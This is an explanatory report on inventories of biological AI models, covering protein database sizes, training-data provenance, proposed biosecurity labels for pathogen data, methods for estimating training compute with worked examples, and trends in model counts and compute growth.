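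MGnify is a metagenomic database. To build one, researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents, then work out which proteins it codes for. This yields enormous numbers of sequences with little information about what the proteins do or which organism they come from. Most entries are fragments that lack one end of the protein.

### Why 7 billion is only a rough total

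Epoch AI listed six large collections of protein sequences in 2024. Adding up their sizes gives about 8.3 billion, but this counts some proteins several times. A protein in UniProtKB is also in UniParc, and UniRef draws on both. It may turn up yet again in BFD, a collection that includes UniProtKB and another large set called MetaClust. Epoch AI therefore added only the parts that it considered separate:

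| Component | Sequences |
|---|---|
| UniParc | 596 million |
| MGnify | 3 billion |
| Soil catalogue from BFD | 2 billion |
| Marine catalogue from BFD | 292 million |
| MetaClust | 1.59 billion |
| Total | about 7.5 billion |

With UniProtKB in place of UniParc, the total is 7.1 billion. Epoch AI rounded this to roughly 7 billion and called the calculation imprecise.

Epoch AI's total is probably somewhat high for the databases it covers. BFD's four components (soil, marine, MetaClust and UniProtKB) add up to about 4.1 billion sequences, but BFD has only 2.5 billion. The other 1.6 billion must have been duplicates or sequences that its makers filtered out. Epoch AI's total includes three of the four components at full size. It counts both MGnify and MetaClust in full, and these may overlap because both come from environmental samples.

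Later efforts to merge the databases produced a range of totals. Microsoft combined UniRef with eight metagenomic databases and removed duplicates, leaving 3.34 billion sequences. Biohub's *ESM Atlas*, a 2026 dataset from the research organisation that now develops the ESM models, starts from more than 6.8 billion sequences after deduplication. That total is close to the 2024 estimate but only weakly confirms it, because the databases had two more years to grow. MGnify alone had grown by 20% between 2022 and 2023.

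The answer also depends on how different two proteins must be to count separately. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, the model card for a 2026 successor to ESM-2, the developers grouped sequences at 70% identity. This left 83 million clusters from UniRef, 372 million from MGnify and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute, an American sequencing centre. A regulator who wants to know how much protein data developers have left to use should ask for the threshold as well as the total. In 2024 Epoch AI judged the public stock to be nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used. That ratio is out of date because Biohub trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, well over a third of the number in its own atlas.

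### Which datasets developers use

UniRef50 was the most widely used dataset in Epoch AI's 2024 list, with 23 models. UniRef90 had 11 and the PDB had 6. The order had changed by 2026, when Epoch AI found that, of the 1,009 models with dataset information, 159 used the PDB, 93 used UniProt, 69 used ChEMBL and 38 used GISAID.

Most of the change probably comes from the wider scope of the newer database, rather than from developers moving from sequences to structures. The 2024 list consisted mostly of protein language models, for which UniRef is the standard training set, so ChEMBL, a database of small molecules, was unlikely to appear. The 2026 database includes hundreds of models for protein engineering and small-molecule design. The PDB is useful for both, since a program that designs a molecule to fit a protein usually needs the protein's shape. GISAID's place is partly due to the category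 for pathogen models.

Naming also affects the ranking. The 2026 instructions treat "UniRef" and "UniProt" as separate standard names, but Epoch AI reports no figure for UniRef. Since GISAID ranks fourth with 38 models, either UniRef has no more than 38 or the models that use it are included in UniProt's 93. Some developers may also write "UniProt" when they mean UniRef50. A fairer comparison would include only protein language models trained from scratch in each period and group all UniProt family databases under one name.

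### Data inherited from a base model

Fine-tuning distorts these counts further. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes ESM-2 on 5,000 enzymes. Its paper describes the enzymes in detail, so the inventory's compiler enters them as the training data. But ESM-2 was already trained on UniRef50, which contained about 50 million clusters in the 2021 release that Maiwald and colleagues used to reproduce the model. The record would cover only about one ten-thousandth of the sequences used to train the finished model.

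Such models are common. Of the 253 fine-tunes in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 58 build on ESM-2, 15 on another protein language model called ProtBERT, and 7 each on AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2, which generates protein sequences. If none of the 58 ESM-2 fine-tunes already counts towards UniProt, adding them would raise its total from 93 to 151, almost level with the PDB. Much of the apparent lead of structural data may therefore arise because compilers don't count the data used to train a fine-tune's base model.

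Base-model links fix much of this. The 2026 database has a field called "Is a finetune of" and a reverse field called "Is the base model for". A user can reconstruct what a model was trained on by listing its own datasets, following the link to its base model, adding that model's datasets, and repeating until there is no further base. If someone discovers a problem in ESM-2's training data, they can use the reverse field to find the 58 models that may have inherited it.

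This works only if the base model has a good record of its own. ESM-2 dates from 2022, before the period the 2026 database covers, so a user may have to look for its training data in the older dataset. Most entries there list no training data. The older dataset also allows only one base per model, which is awkward for a system that joins a protein model to a chemistry model.

Other kinds of inheritance may leave no link. Biohub trained ESMFold2, a structure predictor, on top of ESMC while keeping ESMC's weights frozen. Epoch AI's 2026 instructions reserve the fine-tune field for models whose developers changed the base model's weights. The field for models that a system "uses" applies only to agents. Read strictly, neither field would connect ESMFold2 to ESMC, although ESMFold2 can't work without it. Developers can also train on another model's output. ESM3-open's training data included 236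 million protein structures, over a thousand times as many as the PDB held in early 2024. Nearly all of them must therefore have been predictions, and the predicting model's errors could pass into ESM3-open without it reusing any of that model's weights.

### What a field for pathogen data would need

Epoch AI records whether developers removed hazardous training data, which it counts as a safeguard, but it has no field for whether such data is present. A model with no recorded removal may have been trained on every virus in GenBank, or it may be a chemistry model trained on no viral data.

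Dataset names help only a little in identifying models trained on viral data. GISAID is an obvious sign, but UniRef50 contains viral proteins too. Maiwald and colleagues found 434,907 in their copy, or 0.88% of all sequences, and virus families that infect humans accounted for only 0.11% of all sequences. Nobody would notice if a developer removed those families, because the recorded size would fall only from 49.51 million to 49.46 million sequences.

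A yes-or-no field for "viral data removed" would be too crude, because different exclusions would get the same "yes". The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. For the open version of ESM3, whose weights the public can download, the developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its model card. The field also has to apply to a specific version of a model, because these ESM3 exclusions concern the open version.

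In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale that sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures |
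| BDL-2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Measurements of which species and tissues a virus can infect |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Laboratory tests of these properties |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Sequences linked to measured changes in these properties |

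The levels are meant to control access to newly created data, with no restrictions at BDL-0 and the strictest at BDL-4. An inventory could also use them to label existing datasets. This would add information that a size field can't provide, since a few thousand laboratory measurements might be assigned a higher level than an archive of millions of plain sequences.

The scale would need work first. It covers only viruses, so the bacterial and toxin proteins that ESM3's developers removed would count as BDL-0. Its definitions also depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in older research rules as too vague for consistent decisions. They want an expert board to replace the general wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities. They also assume that laboratory measurements matter more than sequences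 alone, though they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If sequence-only models keep improving, some BDL-1 data may belong at a higher level.

Maiwald and colleagues show one way to apply such labels to a real dataset, though the work is laborious. They used each protein's entry in a standard catalogue of species to identify the viral ones, then used a database of viruses and their hosts to find the families that infect eukaryotes or humans. They then checked the human-infecting group against government control lists. They had to add nine listed groups by hand because the names did not match, and three more viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. The share of UniRef50 affected also depended heavily on how they defined "viral", rising from 0.88% to 4.8% when they also removed proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

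Messier sources would take more effort. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for genome models on viral data, used a language model to sort more than 8,000 inconsistent descriptions of virus hosts from public records into eight groups. Many metagenomic proteins have no known host or species to sort by. Biohub's card for ESMC lists the model's three training databases, one of them metagenomic, but does not record whether the developers removed any viral proteins. A compiler working only from the card would have to enter "unknown", which the field should keep separate from "none".

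Labels would also need dates, because the rules for a dataset could change after a model had trained on it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for data controls in *Science*. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), responded by raising the early months of that pandemic, when researchers urgently needed viral data. The fuller proposal addresses this concern by recommending that governments lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. A compiler would therefore need to record which version of the rules applied.

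The most workable design may be a few short fields: the highest level of data known to be present, the rule and version used to decide it, what the developers removed, and whether the answer comes from the model's own data or its base model's. The last field matters because the effects of excluding data from a base model do not reliably carry over to models built from it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing viral proteins and restored most of what the models had lost, so a model built from a filtered one needs its own entry.

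## Estimating how much computing a model took

Developers describe their training data far more often than they state how much computing the training took, so people who compile inventories usually have to estimate the amount. Epoch AI has two main methods for doing this. One uses the model's size and the amount of data it processed, and the other uses the chips the developers used and how long they ran them.

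### Counting the operations

The first method uses a formula that is standard for language models:

C = 6 × N × D

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

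Epoch AI prefers this method when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran. The formula suits protein language models, many of which are transformers, like the models behind chatbots, but it works less well for other biological models.

Computing is hard to estimate for structure predictors because they often use the same parameters several times. In *xTrimoPGLM*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe a structure predictor, xT-Fold, whose folding part has only about 90 million parameters. During training, they ran each protein through this part again up to three times, choosing the number at random. The folding part also works on pairs of amino acids, and a protein of 400 amino acids has 160,000 pairs, so counting each amino acid as one token would make the estimate far too low.

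The formula also underestimates the computing for long sequences, because it leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the others in its input. For DNABERT, which takes at most 512 tokens at a time, Epoch AI's more detailed formulas imply that the missing work is only about 11% of the formula's answer. If the same network took 100,000 tokens at a time, the missing work would be about 22 times the formula's answer.

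Sometimes 6 is too many. The model in *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, learns from DNA and from protein representations that the team computed with ESM-2. The team ran ESM-2 once over 26 million proteins without changing its weights, so only the two operations for prediction applied:

2 × 1,024 tokens × 26 million proteins × 150 million parameters ≈ 8.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This calculation uses a maximum protein length of 1,024, but most proteins are shorter. Developers often pad short sequences with blank tokens, which the chips process like any others, so the maximum length can give a fair estimate of the computing even when it overstates the data. Taking N from a model's name can also introduce a small error. The same team found that the version of Evo 2 labelled "7B" has 6.5 billion parameters.

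For unusual designs, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer, using a published table of formulas. The formula for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image or map, appears to be wrong because it leaves out the size of the filter and squares the height and width of the input. For a 200-by-200 map of amino-acid pairs and 3-by-3 filters, the result is about 4,400 times too high. It is unclear whether any estimate in the dataset relies on this formula.

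### Estimating from the hardware

The second method ignores the model's design:

C = n × t × p × u

- n is the number of chips.
- t is the training time in seconds.
- p is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- u is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach on average.

This makes the hardware-based estimate useful for structure predictors and other models that the first formula handles badly, if the paper gives the type and number of chips and the training time. Even then, a chip's peak speed depends on the numerical precision the developers chose. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, reported one week of training on a single V100 chip but not the precision, and Epoch AI estimates that this omission alone could change the result fourfold.

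Utilisation is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs spread over many chips, but none of the 368 entries in its 2025 dataset has a value in the utilisation field. A small laboratory's utilisation could be well below that range if its software leaves chips idle while data loads.

### DNABERT by both methods

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *DNABERT*, report that training took about 25 days on eight NVIDIA 2080 Ti chips. Epoch AI's notes assume a peak speed of 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation:

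8 × (25 × 24 × 3,600) × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

For the operation count, the paper gives 120,000 training steps, each with 2,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. That makes about 123 billion tokens. Epoch AI took the number of parameters as 110 million:

6 × (1.1 × 10⁸) × (512 × 2,000 × 120,000) ≈ 8.11 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

*DNABERT-2* (2023), which introduced a successor, reports that the original model's training data contained 2.75 billion bases, so the model went through the data about 45 times. Using the size of the dataset for D, without counting these repeats, would have made the estimate about 45 times too low.

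Epoch AI combined its two results by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(1.4 × 10²⁰ × 8.11 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁰ FLOP

But the same documentation lists DNABERT as having 16 million parameters. Using that number lowers the operation count about sevenfold, to 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and the geometric mean to about 4 × 10¹⁹.

The original paper shows that the smaller number, 16 million parameters, is wrong for DNABERT. Ji and colleagues used the design of BERT-base, a text model with about 110 million parameters. That design has 12 layers, each with 768 units and 12 attention heads, and by Epoch AI's formula the attention parts alone need about 28 million parameters. Some other sample values listed for DNABERT also conflict with the paper, including four chips of a different type and a text model, SciBERT, as its base. The 16 million may therefore belong to another model.

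But 110 million is slightly too high. BERT-base needs parameters for each of about 30,000 word pieces, while the largest version of DNABERT has a vocabulary of only 4,101 tokens. *DNABERT-2* gives 86 to 89 million parameters for the four versions, and NVIDIA got 86 million when it rebuilt the model. With 89 million, the operation count is 6.6 × 10¹⁹ and the geometric mean is 9.6 × 10¹⁹, about 10% below Epoch AI's result.

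The hardware estimate is more uncertain. Ji and colleagues trained four versions but do not state whether the 25 days cover one or all four. If the 25 days cover all four, the hardware estimate for each version drops to 3.5 × 10¹⁹. If they cover one, the corrected operation count implies that the chips ran at only about 14% of the assumed peak speed.

### xTrimoPGLM-100B by both methods

The operation count for xTrimoPGLM-100B is simpler, because Chen and colleagues report both numbers:

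6 × (100 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1 × 10¹² tokens) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The trillion tokens again include repeats. The dataset held about 200 billion amino acids, so the model went through it about five times on average. A compiler who used the dataset's size instead of the trillion tokens would get 1.2 × 10²³.

Epoch AI also gives the hardware, 768 A100 chips, and the dates, 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 14.1 million seconds. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for such models. At full speed, the cluster would have performed:

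768 × (1.41 × 10⁷) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing 6 × 10²³ by this gives an average utilisation of about 18%. The chips may have run inefficiently, or the dates may include breakdowns, pauses or other experiments on the same cluster. The model may also have been trained on more tokens than reported. A preprint from July 2023 described the training as still under way, and Epoch AI warned that the final amount might be higher. The December 2024 version still gives 1 trillion tokens, which makes this explanation less likely.

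If Chen and colleagues had not reported the number of tokens, a compiler who assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to nearly three times the operation count. DNABERT's utilisation was also below that range, at 14%, if the 25 days refer to one version. Two models are too few to set a new default, but they suggest that hardware estimates for biological models may tend to be too high.

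### How sure the estimates are

Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The last column applies these ranges to the 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP recorded for DNABERT, which Epoch AI labels "Confident".

| Label | Margin | Range around 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ to 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
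| Likely | Within 10 times | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Speculative | Within 31 times | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ to 3.4 × 10²¹ |

An entry is labelled "Confident" if the developers reported all the necessary numbers, or if the compiler had to guess only the utilisation. Missing details such as the numerical precision can lower the label to "Likely". Estimates based on plausible guesses about the chips and the training time, such as the one for GPT-4, are usually "Speculative". Entries that are unknown, unverified or known to be wrong have separate labels.

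One label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever recorded value is least certain. An entry with no compute estimate can therefore still be "Confident", so users have to check that the compute field holds a value. Epoch AI's documentation does not describe any test of whether nine in ten true values fall within the stated ranges. The ranges are wide enough to cover most wrong guesses about utilisation, but a wrong input can still put an estimate outside them. For example, the operation count for DNABERT calculated with 16 million parameters falls outside the "Confident" range.

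### Adding the base model's compute

For a fine-tune, Epoch AI's 2025 dataset adds the base model's training compute to that of the fine-tuning, and records the fine-tuning separately as well. Take again the laboratory that fine-tunes ESM-2 on 5,000 enzymes. If it uses the 650-million-parameter version, and goes ten times through enzymes of 200 amino acids each, the operation counts are:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × (6.5 × 10⁸) × (5,000 × 200 × 10) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
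- Base model, trained on about 1 trillion tokens: 6 × (6.5 × 10⁸) × 10¹² ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

The laboratory did about one hundred-thousandth of the computing, so the total for its model is practically the same as for ESM-2. The total shows how much training lies behind a model's abilities. The laboratory's own share is the right figure for judging what it has the resources to do. Adding up the totals across an inventory would be misleading, because the sum would include ESM-2's training again for every model built on it.

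Under Epoch AI's rule, the total also includes the training compute of base models that developers use as components without altering them. *C3P* includes the compute for running ESM-2, but its description of the calculation does not mention the compute for training it. That would be about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 150-million-parameter version, over a hundred times more.

The 2026 database, by contrast, probably omits the base model's compute from its entries for fine-tuned models. Epoch AI instructed the language model that read the papers to enter a compute figure only if the paper stated one, and never to calculate one. A paper about a fine-tuned model is likely to state only the compute used for fine-tuning, if it states any. Anyone merging the two datasets would first need to add the base models' compute to these entries.

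### The largest models in 2026

The compute figures in Epoch AI's 2026 database range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a small share of the models have one. Epoch AI equates the lower end with roughly a day of computing on one chip. That fits older chips better than recent ones, since an A100 at 30% utilisation would need only about 18 minutes. A run at the upper end costs millions of dollars.

The largest biological models are at or slightly above that upper end.

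| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, 2025 | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Operation count, with 9.3 trillion tokens |
| EDEN, largest version | Basecamp Research, 2026 | 28 billion | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | Developer's figure |
| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | 98 billion | over 10²⁴ | Developer's figure |
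| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University, 2023 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | Operation count |
| ESMC 6B | Biohub, 2026 | 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ | Developer's figure |

EDEN is a family of genome models from the British company Basecamp Research, which trained the largest on 1,008 NVIDIA chips. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, a conference paper on the method, reports 9.7 trillion training tokens. The resulting estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations is only about a sixth below the company's own number. According to Biohub's *ESM3* page, EvolutionaryScale believed when it released ESM3 that no one had ever used more computing on a biological model.

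Biohub's *ESMC 6B* model card reports 2.37 × 10²³ floating-point operations for a smaller model that its developers trained for much longer. Dividing that figure by six times the model's 6 billion parameters gives about 6.6 trillion training tokens. If the 2.8 billion proteins in the training data average 200 amino acids, the model went through them about a dozen times.

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest biological training runs used about a hundred times less computing than those of frontier LLMs. The gap may now be wider. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 500 times as much as EDEN. This hardware estimate is based on a company's likely stock of chips, three months of training and 40% utilisation, so it could easily be a few times too high or too low.

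### Whether more computing makes a better biological model

Within a family of protein language models, those trained with more compute usually perform better. Chen and colleagues compared models from the ESM-2 and xTrimoPGLM families and found that each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor, performance on protein tasks improved by a roughly constant amount. xTrimoPGLM-100B beat earlier methods on 15 of 18 tasks. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* likewise reports that the information about protein structure in its models grew predictably with compute.

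Using much more computing can bring only small gains. xT-Fold is built on xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 33 times as much computing as the version of ESM-2 used in the older ESMFold. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, xT-Fold scored 0.86 to ESMFold's 0.85 on one set of proteins and 0.70 to 0.65 on a harder set. On the harder set, xT-Fold did worse than methods such as AlphaFold 2, which look up related proteins before making a prediction. Chen and colleagues also found that performance on 12% of their tasks might get worse as training went on.

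Compute is a poor guide to capability across different kinds of model. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models take about ten times as much computing as the leading specialised models, yet AlphaFold 2 is a specialised model. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a security organisation's review of recent developments, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general biological models on specific tasks. Better methods also let models do more with the same amount of computing. ESMC took less than half the computing of xTrimoPGLM-100B, yet Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2, the structure predictor built on ESMC, matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3.

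*DNABERT-2* includes a cleaner test of how much the training data matters. It compares two versions of a genome model called Nucleotide Transformer, each with about 2.5 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so each took about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The version trained only on human genomes scored 61.4 on average across 28 datasets, and the version trained on 850 species scored 66.9. DNABERT-2, also trained on many species, scored 66.8 with about one twenty-fifth of the computing. Its developers ran the comparison and fine-tuned the larger models with a method that takes less computing, which might have put those models at a disadvantage against DNABERT-2. That does not affect the comparison between the two versions of Nucleotide Transformer.

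Adding computing without new data can even make a model worse. *Training compute-optimal protein language models* reports on over 300 models of up to 10.7 billion parameters. When researchers repeated the UniRef database during training, models that predict the next amino acid improved less and less. Models that fill in hidden amino acids began to overfit, fitting the training data too closely to do well on new proteins. Adding proteins from environmental samples countered both problems.

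This evidence largely supports Epoch AI's decision to put less weight on compute in 2026. Epoch AI argued that progress in biology seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for capabilities that could be misused. It also said that compute is much harder to estimate for biological models than for language models, because biological models have so many different designs.

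### Why an inventory should still record it

Villalobos and Atanasov argued, when they presented the 2025 dataset, that compute estimates show how heavily the field is investing in scale and where progress might stall. Without these estimates, nobody could check whether data is the main limit, or notice if that changed. Compute also indicates who could train a model from scratch. A university group can train a model with 10²⁰ FLOP on a few chips, as DNABERT's developers did, but few groups could pay for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

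An inventory is more useful for estimating compute if it records, alongside each estimate, the number of parameters, the number of tokens including repeats, the type and number of chips, the training time, the precision and the method used. The 2026 database does this in part. Epoch AI barred the language model from calculating compute but had it save any passage about hardware or training time so that a person could make an estimate later. Epoch AI's notes on DNABERT show the benefit, because anyone who finds a better parameter count can quickly correct the estimate.

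## Measuring growth in number and scale

Epoch AI's inventories held nearly 100 models in January 2024, 368 in June 2025 and 1,196 in February 2026. The totals grew about 2.5-fold a year between the first two inventories and almost sixfold a year between the last two, but these rates are not reliable measures of growth in the number of biological AI models, because Epoch AI changed what it counted and how it searched each time.

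### Three totals under three sets of rules

Epoch AI's 2024 list covered sequence models, whereas the 2025 dataset also included models trained on other biological data, such as images of cells. A cell-image model released in 2021 would therefore be missing from the 2024 total but could appear in the 2025 total, adding to the apparent growth even though it was not new.

The 2026 figure is even harder to compare. Epoch AI changed the scope again, automated most of the search, and limited the database to releases since around September 2024. The 1,196 models were therefore released over about a year and a half, while the 368 go back to the field's early years. Adding the two numbers would not give a consistent measure of growth, because Epoch AI did not run the automated search on the earlier period.

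The 2026 database alone implies that developers released about 70 eligible models a month. It has a field for release dates, and the same rules apply to every entry, so a user could count entries by month and look for a trend. But the database covers only seventeen months, and the counts for the last few would probably be too low because academic indexes take time to list new papers.

### Counting by release date

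A sound measure of growth would need one search of the whole period, with one set of rules, and a count of models by release year. Even then, keywords chosen in 2025 would suit recent papers better than older ones, which used other terms, so the count would exaggerate growth. Requiring a minimum number of citations would understate it, because older papers have had longer to collect them.

The Global Risk Index comes closest to this design, since its team assembled the whole list in one project. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, almost as many of its tools came out in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. This implies slower growth than it may seem to. Suppose that developers released one unit of tools in 2019 and that the number grew by a factor g every year:

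- 2019 to 2022: 1 + g + g² + g³
- 2023 and 2024: g⁴ + g⁵

The two sums are equal when g is about 1.27, so steady growth would have been at most about 27% a year. At that rate, the yearly number of new tools doubles about every three years. The true rate could be higher if the team searched before papers from late 2024 were indexed.

Zakaria's slides describe all eight categories of tool as "growing rapidly". That is a fair description of 27% growth a year, but it is not evidence of anything close to a sixfold rise. She also reports that most of the 57 finalists emerged in the 18 months before the research. The team picked those tools because they were at the frontier, so recent ones would dominate the shortlist even if the field produced the same number of tools every year.

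Apparent growth also depends heavily on each inventory's counting rules. At most half of the tools in the index date from 2023–2024, which makes fewer than 280 a year. Epoch AI's 2026 database implies about 840 a year for the period just after. The field may have grown, but the threefold difference more likely reflects Epoch AI's wider scope and its separate entries for different versions of a model.

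Counts of papers can go back much further than counts of models. Rodrigues, Parise and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for genomic science*, searched four databases for work on AI in genomics and found 1,131 records (coincidentally the same as the number of tools in the index). The yearly number rose from 2 in 2001 to 260 in the first eight months of 2025, and 94% of the records date from 2018 or later. There was no clear trend before 2017. Since then, a straight line fits well, with yearly output rising by about 31 papers each year. This would mean that percentage growth is falling and the field is maturing, but the line seems to treat the eight months of 2025 as a full year. At the same pace, the whole year would have produced about 390 papers, well above the line.

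Part of this rise may also come from a change in vocabulary. The PubMed query that Rodrigues and colleagues printed for their main review searches titles and abstracts for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and several older phrases, but not for "machine learning" or "deep learning". If they used the same terms for the yearly counts, they would have missed a 2014 paper on machine learning unless it also called its method AI. A similar paper from 2024 probably would use that term and so be counted.

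That last sentence needs a different search to test it, and one exists for a neighbouring field.

*Progress and trends on machine learning in proteomics during 1997-2024* reports 5,156 publications on machine learning in the large-scale study of proteins and describes their growth as exponential. Output stayed below 100 a year until 2010, then climbed steeply. The rise therefore does not depend on papers using the label "AI". Neither count measures the number of new models, because both include reviews and many papers apply a model that somebody else built.

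### The 2024 estimate of compute growth

More models need not mean larger ones, so Epoch AI measured growth in training compute separately. Its method in both analyses was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and a and b are the numbers to fit. On this scale, a straight line means that compute grows by a constant factor of 10ᵇ a year. If b is 1, compute grows tenfold every year.

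In 2024 Epoch AI plotted the training compute of 46 biological AI systems published between 2018 and 2023. A single line fitted the data badly because small and large training runs were mixed together, so Epoch AI removed the smallest runs in each 365-day period before fitting the line. It had no principled way to choose the cut-off, so it tried removing the bottom 20%, 30% and 40%. The estimated growth in training compute ranged from 8.7 to 10.4 times a year, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for language models and more than twice its estimate for vision models.

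The close agreement shows that the choice among these cut-offs made little difference. It does not give a margin of error, and Epoch AI published none for this estimate. Epoch AI also assumed in all three fits that compute grew at a constant rate, so a fast early period and a slower later one would have appeared as a single average rate.

### Allowing for a slowdown

By 2025 Epoch AI had a larger dataset, and Villalobos and Atanasov reported that training compute and dataset sizes had both risen quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly since. Epoch AI also tested the slowdown in compute. It started with 361 models, 163 of which had compute estimates, and split those 163 into 66 protein language models (including some for DNA and RNA) and 97 specialised models, such as AlphaFold.

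Measuring language models and specialised models separately removes a possible source of false growth. The largest language models take far more computing than the largest specialised ones, so average compute in a mixed list rises whenever language models make up a growing share of it, even if neither kind is getting larger. This may have inflated the 2024 estimate, which mixed the two.

Within each group, Epoch AI kept a model only if it was among the four largest published up to that point. This "rolling top four" left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. Recent growth was much slower than the 2024 estimate:

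| Analysis | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, lowest of the three results | 8.7 times | 3.8 months |
| 2024, highest of the three results | 10.4 times | 3.6 months |
| Later, protein language models | 3.7 times (2.0 to 6.0) | 6.4 months (4.6 to 12) |
| Later, specialised models | 2.2 times (1.1 to 7.4) | 10.5 months (4.2 months to 7.3 years) |

The doubling time in months is 12 × log(2) ÷ log(yearly growth factor). Because growth compounds, differences in the yearly rate widen over time. Over three years, compute grows by a factor of 729 at 9 times a year, about 51 at 3.7 times, and about 11 at 2.2 times.

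### How Epoch AI tested for a break

Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two straight segments that meet at a "breakpoint". It tried every month as the breakpoint that left at least five models in each segment. It required the segments to join because there was too little data to measure a sudden jump.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since it can bend by zero. To decide whether the bend was worth having, Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and charges for complexity:

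BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

- k is the number of quantities the analyst fits.
- n is the number of data points.
- L is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if the fitted line were correct.

Lower scores are better. With 18 models, ln(n) is about 2.9, so each extra quantity lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than 2.9 points.

The bent line scored better in both groups, by 2.09 points for protein language models and 6.67 for specialised models. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of about 2 is weak evidence and a gap above 6 is strong. But with so few models, one or two unusual ones could determine the result.

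Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate how much its result depended on the particular models in its dataset. A program draws models at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then repeats the analysis on the new set. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

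The difference in BIC ranged from −37.04 to +4.18 for protein language models and from −39.0 to +4.05 for specialised models, where a negative number favours the bend. Both ranges include zero, so a noticeable share of the redrawn datasets gave no support for a bend. The evidence favours a slowdown in each group but does not establish one.

### How the choices move the result

Epoch AI usually defines the frontier as the ten largest models. It chose four here because ten brought in models far from the frontier, while keeping only the record-holder left just 11 models per group. It published the results for all three:

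| Models kept | Language models: break | Language models: recent growth | Specialised: break | Specialised: recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | May 2021 | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Top 4 | May 2021 | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Top 10 | September 2021 | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

Language models seem to be growing faster than specialised ones with the top four, but more slowly with the top ten. The break in the trend for specialised models also moves by two years. The top-ten intervals range from growth factors below 1, which mean falling compute, to growth as fast, or nearly as fast, as before.

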